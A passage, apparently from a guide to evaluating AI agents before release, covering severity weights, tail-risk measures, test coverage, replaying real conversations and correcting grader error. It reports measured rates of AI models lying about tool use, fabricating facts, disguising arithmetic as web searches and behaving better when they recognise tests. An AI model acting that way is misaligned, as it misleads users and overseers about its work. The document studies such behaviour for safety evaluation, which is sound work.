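But the result depends on the cost of 500 for a failed deletion, which somebody at the retailer had to choose. If a failed deletion costs 100, the old version loses 0.180 per request and the new one loses 0.172, so the new version is better. In 100,000 requests, the new version's improvements on routine work are worth 7,650 units, and its extra failed refunds cost about 5,140. The remaining gain of about 2,510 is divided among 16.7 extra failed deletions, so the two versions break even when a failed deletion costs about 150.

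The retailer can test the refund cost in the same way. If a failed refund costs more than about 74, the new version is worse even if failed deletions cost nothing. The new version is also worse if a failed deletion does cost 500, whatever a failed refund costs. These limits help more than a single score, because a manager who can't say whether a lost account is as bad as 400 or 600 wrong answers may still be sure that it is worse than 150.

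Grading individual outcomes can change the result again. Suppose the new version erased the wrong account in two of its six failed deletions, at 500 each, and refused a valid request in the other four, at 1 each. Its loss falls from 0.252 to 0.185. If the old version's single failure was a wrong deletion, its loss stays at 0.193, and the new version is slightly better. If that failure was a refusal, the old version's loss falls to 0.177, and the old version is better. The ranking therefore depends on how one trial is graded.

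A weighted score can therefore mislead anyone who sees it alone. The retailer should report the range of costs over which the ranking stays the same, and show the number and severity of failures in each segment beside the score.

### The Princeton measures of compliance and harm

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton give violations weights between 0 and 1 instead of measuring them in money or customer time. Their study appeared in February 2026, and they revised it for the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

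They used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. On τ-bench, they kept 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o then checked the full record of each run for violations of a list of constraints. On τ-bench, violations included changes the customer had not authorized, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions that a customer had talked the agent into. On GAIA, they included invented facts and harmful code.

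If N is the number of tasks, compliance is the share of tasks without a violation:

S_comp = (tasks with no violation) / N.

Harm severity looks only at the tasks that do have one. Each of these gets a weight w, which is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If a task has several violations, the most severe one sets the weight, so a string of small errors can't outweigh one grave error. Then

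S_harm = 1 − (average of w over tasks with a violation).

For both measures, higher is better. The combined safety score follows the classical definition of risk as probability times severity:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

On τ-bench, the most capable model from each provider followed the rules best, and recent models broke them much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. According to Princeton University's web page on the findings, grave violations are rare but persist, and they can still rule out a deployment.

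Whether most violations count as mild depends partly on how the researchers converted the judge's scores. The judge, GPT-4o, rated errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high" severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. They counted errors that the instructions called medium as low. A leak rated 7 would therefore receive a weight of 0.5, half the weight of an action rated 9.

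Very different agents can also have the same combined score. Suppose one agent commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and otherwise obeys the rules. Its compliance is 0.99 and its harm score is 0, so its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Another agent commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Its compliance is 0.96 and its harm score is 0.75, so its safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. If a high-severity violation means wrongly erasing an account and a low-severity one means getting a fee slightly wrong, few shops would consider the two agents equally safe.

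The harm score can also mislead when read by itself. If the agent with 1% high-severity violations also committed low-severity ones in another 9% of tasks, the average weight of its violations would fall from 1 to 0.325. Its harm score would rise from 0 to 0.675, which suggests improvement, although the agent had only become worse. Readers need the number of violations at each severity level to see this.

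The researchers' overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out so that good results on those three measures cannot make up for rare catastrophes, though they concede that this makes the score incomplete. If safety were a fourth equal part, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points overall. Within the safety score itself, however, fewer small violations can still make up for a catastrophe.

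### Where the weights come from

Other scoring schemes use very different ratios. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) deducts 0.15 for each low-severity violation by an agent and 0.30 for each high-severity one, so two low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation. It also counts every repetition in full. An agent that commits four low-severity violations of the same kind in one task loses 0.60, whereas Rabanser and colleagues would give the whole task a weight of 0.25.

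Translation evaluation has used severity weights for longer. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, an annotator gives each error in a translation a category and a severity, and the score is a weighted sum of the errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each weight, they resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They chose 5 as the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. In their scheme, a minor punctuation error counts 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse counts 25. They dropped MQM's "critical" level because its meaning depends on context and they expected annotators to disagree about it.

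Even the standard MQM weights vary between descriptions. Freitag and colleagues give the recommended weight for a major error as 10. *LQM* (2026), a newer scheme for translation, takes weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors from the original MQM equation. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) describes the MQM weights as 1, 5 and 10. In that paper's comparison with three other sets, these weights were the most stable. Raising only the critical weight from 10 to 15 reduced the paper's measure of ranking stability from 0.27 to 0.05.

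*First, do NOHARM* weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. Its authors also chose these weights by searching for the ones that gave the most stable ranking.

| Scheme | Subject | Weights | Mildest errors equal to one of the gravest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* | Agents | 0.15, 0.30 | 2 |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Agents | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4 |
| Freitag and colleagues | Translation | 1, 5 (special cases 0.1 and 25) | 5, leaving out the special cases |
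| *First, do NOHARM* | Medical advice | 1, 8, 24 | 24 |
| *LQM* | Translation | 1, 5, 25 | 25 |
| The retailer | Customer service | 1, 5, 50, 500 | 500 |

A stable ranking is useful in a benchmark that compares systems, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Giving catastrophes almost no weight could also make a ranking very stable, because catastrophes are rare and add noise. A retailer can choose better weights by estimating the cost of failures directly from unrecovered refunds, staff time and lost customers.

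The translation study also suggests that careful grading may matter more than the choice of weights. One human translation from English to German came last of ten entries in an earlier evaluation by researchers and translators. It came third when professional translators marked errors under MQM, and also third when other professionals rated each sentence from 0 to 6 without error weights.

### Ranks that look like quantities

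Engineers had many of the same problems with older risk scores. One common method ranks each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ranks to get a risk priority number. A failure with ranks 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, and one with ranks 3, 4 and 4 scores 48, so the second gets attention first, even if a severity of 10 means a death and a severity of 3 means a scratch. The ranks only put failures in order, but multiplying them assumes that a severity of 10 is twice as bad as a severity of 5.

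A risk matrix is a table that turns a frequency category and a severity category into a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. These matrices can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

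The retailer's figures can illustrate both errors. Suppose the retailer calls a failure frequent if it occurs in at least one request in 1,000, and grave if it costs at least 100. A failure that is both gets high priority, one that is neither gets low priority, and the rest get medium. With the old version, failed refunds are neither frequent nor grave, so their priority is low. Failed deletions are grave but not frequent, so their priority is medium, although they cause a slightly smaller loss than failed refunds (0.017 against 0.019). With the new version, all four kinds of failure get medium priority, so deletions keep the same priority even though they now fail six times as often.

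Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe, which is the usual pattern for an agent whose designers have restricted its dangerous tools. He also notes that nobody can categorize severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users of a matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, similarly criticizes weighted scores because both the scores and the weights can be highly subjective.

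Defenders of matrices mostly accept the critics' mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, thinks a matrix brings some consistency to setting priorities and starts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He objects that the critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them, and that their findings therefore have little bearing on real use. His point carries some weight for a meeting in which people know the details behind each rating, but less for a pre-release report whose readers may see only the final score.

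Expected loss avoids part of Cox's criticism because it uses measured frequencies and costs rather than categories. Someone still has to estimate the costs, and the best argument for writing them down is that a release decision implies them anyway. If the retailer accepts the other costs and releases the new version because it is better for customers overall, it in effect sets the cost of a failed deletion below 150. Writing that cost down lets a colleague object to it, and using the same cost for the next version makes the two decisions comparable.

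A more serious objection to weighting failures by severity is that, even if every weight is right, many small improvements can offset a severe harm. If wrongly erasing an account counts 500 times as much as a wrong answer, an agent can offset one erasure by giving 500 fewer wrong answers, but the better answers go to people other than the one who lost the account. A higher weight only raises the number of wrong answers the agent must avoid to offset the erasure. An organization that considers some harms unacceptable no matter how many other failures the agent avoids needs a separate rule that blocks the release, which the section on release decisions explains.

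### Measuring the worst outcomes

Expected loss averages over all requests. Finance and engineering also use measures that describe only the bad end of the distribution, and *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies two of them to agents. Value at risk at the 1% level is the loss that 99% of runs stay within. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of runs.

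For the retailer's 1,000 test trials, the worst 1% is the ten costliest. If failures again cost 1, 5, 50 and 500 by segment, the old version's ten worst trials are one failed deletion, three failed refunds and six failed order changes. Their average loss is (500 + 150 + 30) / 10 = 68. The new version's ten worst are six failed deletions and four failed refunds, and their average loss is 320.

These figures exaggerate the loss in real use because deletions make up 3% of the tests but only 0.1% of requests. If the retailer weights the results by traffic, the average loss in the worst 1% of requests is 8.4 with the old version and 21.3 with the new one. The value at risk is 5 for both versions because failed refunds and deletions together are so rare that the 1% threshold falls among the failed order changes. Value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that threshold are.

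CVaR is less sensitive than expected loss to the disputed loss assigned to a deletion. If that figure falls from 500 to 100, the old version still does better in the worst 1% of requests, with an average loss of 7.1 against the new version's 13.3. The fall in wrong answers about stock can't offset the failed deletions, because none of those wrong answers are among the worst 1%. Because CVaR counts only those worst requests, it is also a poor guide to whether the agent is useful to most customers.

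*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which higher scores are better. A system scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the other 88%. The worst 10% of runs are the 4% that score 0 and another 6% that score 0.5, so their average is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.3. The average of all runs is 0.92.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for deployment, allows a limit on CVaR as an optional condition alongside the required success rate. The organization writes the limit into its specification before the evaluation. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results could choose the tail size that makes their preferred version look best. Even if the retailer fixes the tail size in advance, its CVaR estimate can rest on very little evidence. One more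 or one fewer failed deletion among the new version's ten worst trials would change their average by 45 points.

Bourigault and colleagues also derive a condition under which CVaR adds nothing to the mean. If the share of runs that fall short of a perfect score is smaller than the tail, the tail contains every failure, and CVaR rises and falls exactly with the mean. A tail of 11% would already contain every failure for both versions of the retailer's agent. If the agent improved until only 0.5% of requests failed in any way, the worst 1% would also contain every failure, and the average loss there would be exactly 100 times the expected loss. To learn more than the mean shows, the evaluator would need a smaller tail, such as the worst 0.1%, which is a single trial in a test set of 1,000.

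## Checking that the tests cover the agent's real work

Pass rates, severity grades and expected losses describe only the situations in the test set. If none of the retailer's 30 deletion tasks includes a database error halfway through, the new version's 80% pass rate on deletions is no evidence of how it would handle one. Coverage is how fully the tests include the tasks, actions and conditions involved in the agent's real work. An evaluator can check much of it before running any trials.

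### Building a coverage table

A coverage table has one row for each segment. Its columns are things that could change the outcome: tools the agent may need, conditions it may encounter, and types of failure the evaluator already knows from complaints or earlier tests. Each cell gives the number of distinct tasks in that segment that involve the column's item. One task can count in several columns.

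| Segment | All tasks | Tool: hand-over to staff | Condition: customer has two accounts | Condition: tool error partway | Known failure: acting twice on a repeated request | Known failure: believing an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests | 700 | 45 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| Reversible order changes | 200 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Refunds | 70 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Account deletions | 30 | 2 | 4 | Untested | Untested | 3 |

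The two gaps are in the segment where mistakes do the most damage. Suppose a customer with two accounts asks the agent to delete one of them. The tool deletes the account but returns an error, so the agent looks the customer up again, finds only the other account and deletes that one too. None of the deletion tasks in the retailer's test set could reveal this mistake.

Each cell gives the number of tasks rather than trials because repeating a task doesn't widen coverage. If the retailer runs each of its three impostor tasks on deletions ten times, it has 30 trials but still only three situations. After the run, the evaluator should also check the logs for whether each condition occurred. For example, if a task is set up to produce an error on the agent's second call to a tool but the agent makes only one call, the trial doesn't test how the agent handles the error.

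An empty cell must appear in the results as untested, never as 100%. A program that searches an empty cell for failures will find none, so this mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues built a rule against it into the test suite for their ordering agent. A slice with no cases gets no score and counts as uncovered, and a slice that loses all its cases fails the check, so nobody can improve the result by deleting awkward tests. The rule flagged four of the 23 slices: routing (the choice of tool), memory, personalization, and the recall of the agent's earlier reflections. It also flagged two slices for having too few cases, one with a single case and the other with three. The suite's perfect score on 238 cases therefore applied to 19 slices.

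A test for the confirmed orders that the agent never placed would have belonged in the empty routing slice. But the rule counts a slice as covered even if it has only one case. The slice for rejecting out-of-scope requests had 11 cases, but none checked whether the agent wrongly rejected questions about what it could do, one of the past faults that the suite missed. Columns for particular conditions make such gaps within a covered row easier to see.

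### Finding what the table leaves out

The table can show gaps only in the rows and columns that someone has listed. The agent's written policies are a good starting point for the list. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study of automatic testing for customer-service agents, uses policy documents to list the behaviours an agent should support, then measures the share of them that valid tests cover. The retailer could likewise list every exception in its refund policy and make sure each has at least one task.

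Policies don't list every way an agent can do harm. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derives rules from the cases in existing safety benchmarks, generates new cases, and calculates an "uncovered rate", the share of unsafe behaviour that the rules don't account for. For an email agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered rate was 31.8% with a simple method of generating cases and 56.4% with the paper's own method. The measured rate therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches, and a low rate may only mean that the search was weak.

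A developer can also measure how much of the agent's program the tests run. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this for ten popular open-source agents in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*. Within the harness, which is the ordinary software around the language model, they looked at the code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool request and carries it out. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code, with a range from 5% to 93%.

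A test can run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the same code, the existing tests caught only 34% of them on average, and only 71% even for the agent with 93% of its lines covered. The researchers also built a test generator, whose tests exposed 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown. These results show that a developer's existing tests can leave much of an agent's decision-making code unchecked. They come from software tests rather than realistic tasks, so the percentages don't measure how well anyone had evaluated the agents as a whole.

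A single coverage score, like an aggregate pass rate, can hide a weak area. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, measures coverage along five dimensions, including the shares of tools and supported models tested. It multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root (a geometric mean), so a zero in any dimension makes the total zero. But if four dimensions are at 100% and one is at 10%, the total is still 63%. A reader needs the table to see that the 10% is for, say, the tools that can delete data.

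### Estimating the overall rate and judging a rare segment

The evaluator needs a sample of tasks in proportion to traffic to estimate how often an agent will fail in ordinary use. That sample will contain too few rare, dangerous requests to judge how the agent handles them, so the evaluator needs to add many more. If 1,000 tasks matched the retailer's traffic, 900 would be information requests, 90 order changes, nine refunds and one a deletion. Collecting 30 deletions this way would take about 30,000 tasks.

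The retailer therefore oversampled. Deletions appear 30 times as often in its tests as in use, and refunds about eight times as often. This skews the plain aggregate, but weighting each segment's pass rate by its traffic share corrects it. For the new version, the weighted pass rate is

0.90 × 96.0% + 0.09 × 90.0% + 0.009 × 84.3% + 0.001 × 80.0% = 95.3%.

The same correction can apply to individual trials. Each trial's weight is its segment's share of traffic divided by that segment's share of the tests.

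| Segment | Share of tests | Traffic share | Weight of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests | 70% | 90% | 1.29 |
| Reversible order changes | 20% | 9% | 0.45 |
| Refunds | 7% | 0.9% | 0.13 |
| Account deletions | 3% | 0.1% | 0.03 |

Reweighting makes the new version look even better, but adds no information about deletions. The weighted score would round to 95.3% if the agent had failed all 30 deletion tasks and to 95.4% if it had passed them all.

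Oversampling makes the retailer's overall estimate only slightly less precise. The standard error, a measure of how much the result varies by chance, is 0.69 percentage points with the retailer's test set and would be 0.66 with 1,000 tasks sampled in proportion to traffic. The difference is small because the retailer still has 700 information requests, which dominate the overall rate. One test set can therefore serve both purposes if the evaluator reports the weighted rate together with the results for each segment.

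An evaluator can use software to pick out the conversations in a large log that are likely to contain rare requests. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes one such method, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify valuable data for safety evaluations. An evaluator who uses such a method to estimate rates should record each conversation's chance of selection, because the weights used in the estimate depend on it.

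Weighting the test results cannot make up for a condition that was never tested. Suppose the tests included no tool errors, but a fifth of real deletion requests run into one. If the new version passes 80% of the other requests, as it did in the tests, its true pass rate on deletions could be anywhere from 64%, if it fails every request with an error, to 84%, if it passes them all. Someone who reports 80% is assuming that tool errors don't change the pass rate.

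### Testing combinations of conditions

The mistaken second deletion described above requires both a customer with two accounts and a tool error. The coverage table could show tasks in both columns even if no task combined the two conditions. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations.

Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of any two conditions, or any three. With three yes-or-no conditions, four deletion tasks cover all the pairs:

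| Task | Customer has two accounts | Customer has an open order | Tool error partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) use the same design to test a program with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. The design saves more tasks as the number of conditions grows, and six well-chosen tasks can cover every pair of ten yes-or-no conditions. Such a set is called a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate them, including ACTS and PICT.

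Studies of how software fails support testing pairs of conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from NIST, the US standards institute, reports that in its research from 1999 to 2004, one or two conditions caused most failures. Progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and none needed more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites estimates that testing all pairs would find 50% to 97% of faults. It also describes a medical device fault that appeared only when four conditions coincided, one of which was that exactly 31 days had passed.

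Evaluators can also count the pairs that an existing test set covers. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft left about 6% of pairs untested. A set of open-source tests for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, left more than half untested.

Tests that cover every pair can still miss faults. The four tasks in the table never combine two accounts, an open order and a tool error, so a failure that needs all three would go unnoticed. The method also covers only conditions that somebody has listed. Kuhn calls the evidence from the six studies "certainly not conclusive". The studies also concern conventional software, which usually gives the same result each time, while an agent may handle a combination correctly once and fail the next time.

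What customers might write is also much harder to reduce to a short list of values. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, compares its method with one that tests combinations of four features, and notes that fully covering its own larger set of features is infeasible. The retailer can fill the gaps in the deletion row with little effort by using a few tasks chosen this way, but they are too few to estimate how often deletions fail.

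### Replaying real conversations

Logs of real use contain combinations that nobody thought to list. A method called deployment simulation takes advantage of this by replaying past conversations with a model that the developer hasn't released yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced it in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain and test it in detail. The method has five steps:

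1. The developer takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind and counts how often it occurs. These counts are the forecasts.
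5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files.

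They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method was to test each model on difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For the disallowed content that both this method and deployment simulation covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the existing method did so in seven (54%).

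Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to those prompts, so the tests showed no change, but the rate of extremist content in real use changed with each new model. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with a change of that size.

The method also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" is the researchers' name for cases where the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search.

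| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall steeply, but the rate more than tripled and ended up 21 times as high as forecast. According to OpenAI, the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7.

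Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, the researchers predicted that their simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming each rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2. The data didn't support this. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

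The simulation's rate estimates were better than those from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this finding as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the results. They had also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

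To find the source of the errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software behind the live service, and they say they have since fixed it.

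Models also rarely recognize replayed conversations as tests, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### The rarest failures that replay can find

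A replay can reveal only failures that are common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be discovered reliably. For the audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues put the threshold at 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. Behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

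This calculation assumes that the audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour with at least ten examples, and there is little evidence on whether it does. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's traffic. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new kind the researchers knew of from that period, and it was fairly common.

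For the retailer, 100,000 logged requests would include about 100 deletions. If the new version fails 20% of them, a replay should show about 20 failures. But if it erases the wrong account in one deletion in 1,000, the replay will probably show no such case. The retailer can do better by replaying every deletion request in its logs and only a sample of the rest. A later section explains how to estimate the rates of even rarer failures. A count of incidents also leaves out their severity. The section on developers' reports discusses severity, using flags from simulating a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

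### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder for agents because each step depends on how a tool responds. Connecting an untested agent to the live customer database could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Recorded responses are safe, but *Agentic Behavior Engineering* points out that they stop being valid once the new version takes a different path. If the old version looked up order A and the new one looks up order B, the recording contains no response for B. Playing responses back in their original order can also make a sound agent fail, because if it makes two harmless lookups in the opposite order, it receives the wrong record for each.

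Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex running on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5 while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, it also misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

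A simulated response can look realistic and still be wrong. A simulator might report that an account was deleted when the real database would have rejected the request, and the agent's next steps would then be poor evidence of how it would act in real use. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* warns that simulators and graders can share blind spots, and in this experiment the same model simulated the responses and judged their realism. Williams and colleagues also give forecasts for GPT-5.5 but don't compare them with its behaviour after release, so the evidence for agents is much weaker than the evidence for chat.

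*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) comes closer to the retailer's situation. It compares 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of a customer-service agent that handles card deliveries. It describes how the two kinds of conversation differ, but it doesn't establish that the simulated company systems behave like the real ones.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore recommends confirming any improvement with a canary, a release to a small share of live traffic. The agent could wrongly delete someone's account during that release, so the retailer should have staff approve each deletion until it ends.

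### When the logs are out of date or missing

Past conversations may not resemble future ones. If the new version can also merge two accounts, customers will start asking for that, and the old logs will contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users wrote caused smaller errors than the test setup did, and they suggest using the most recent conversations available. They caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also regenerate only one response per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how a customer would have reacted to a different answer.

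Logs also depend on earlier decisions about which work the agent received. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that replay can't restore work that never entered the record, such as jobs the system rejected before they reached the queue. If the retailer's website sends business customers straight to a telephone line, the agent's logs contain none of their requests.

Outside evaluators, and companies with a new agent, may have no logs. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. It is a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave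 better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

For agents, public chat data is a much poorer substitute. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) identified six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. The forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the paper's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Few public logs of agents at work exist. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can recognize tests, replays 103 agent sessions from one such collection without letting the model call any tools.

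A retailer with a new agent has better material in its own files. Past emails and calls to its human staff show what customers ask for and roughly how often, which gives a first estimate of the traffic shares. Complaints and records of staff mistakes suggest known failures for the coverage table, and employees can write tasks for any cells still empty. People may write to an agent differently than they speak to a person, so the retailer should treat these shares as provisional and recalculate the weighted pass rate once it has the agent's first logs.

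## Checking the graders and the answer keys

A test set that covers all of an agent's work still gives wrong results if the grader misses real failures, marks sound trials as failures, or uses a wrong answer key. These errors distort the figures for rare failures most.

### Why most flags for rare failures are false

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound trials it leaves unflagged. Suppose 0.2% of 100,000 trials contain a serious failure, and the grader flags 90% of these but also 1% of the sound trials.

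| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound trial | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.18% of the trials, almost six times the true failure rate of 0.2%, and only about 15% of the flags are real. If 20% of the trials had failed, the same grader would have flagged 18.8%, and 96% of the flags would have been real. The false alarms also make changes in the failure rate harder to detect. If serious failures doubled to 0.4% of trials, the flag rate would rise only from 1.18% to 1.36%.

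In a small segment, a single missed failure can reverse a decision. In the earlier example of expected loss, the new version made two wrong deletions and had a loss of 0.185 per request. The old version's only failed deletion was a refusal, and its loss was 0.177. A grader with 90% sensitivity has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two wrong deletions. If it records one of them as a pass, the new version's loss appears to be 0.169, which is lower than the old version's.

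### Correcting the measured rate

Write r for the true failure rate, q for the flag rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from real failures and from sound trials, so

q = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, r = (0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00178 / 0.89 = 0.2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a group of cases graded by both people and the model. If the set is small, the corrected rate can be almost useless. For a grader that wrongly flags 1% of the sound trials, the next table shows the 95% confidence interval (explained in the next section) at different set sizes. The calculation treats the flag rate and the sensitivity as exact.

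| Sound trials in the calibration set | Wrong flags | Range for the wrong-flag rate | Range for the corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0% to 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.4% | 0% to 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.07% to 0.32% |

Even with 3,000 sound trials, the evaluator can't rule out that every flag is false. Reading all 1,178 flagged trials takes much less work. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they find the 180 real failures and discard the false alarms, so only the number of missed failures remains uncertain. If the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity only from 20 known failures, of which the grader caught 18, the range for sensitivity is 68% to 99%, and the range for the failure rate is 0.18% to 0.26%.

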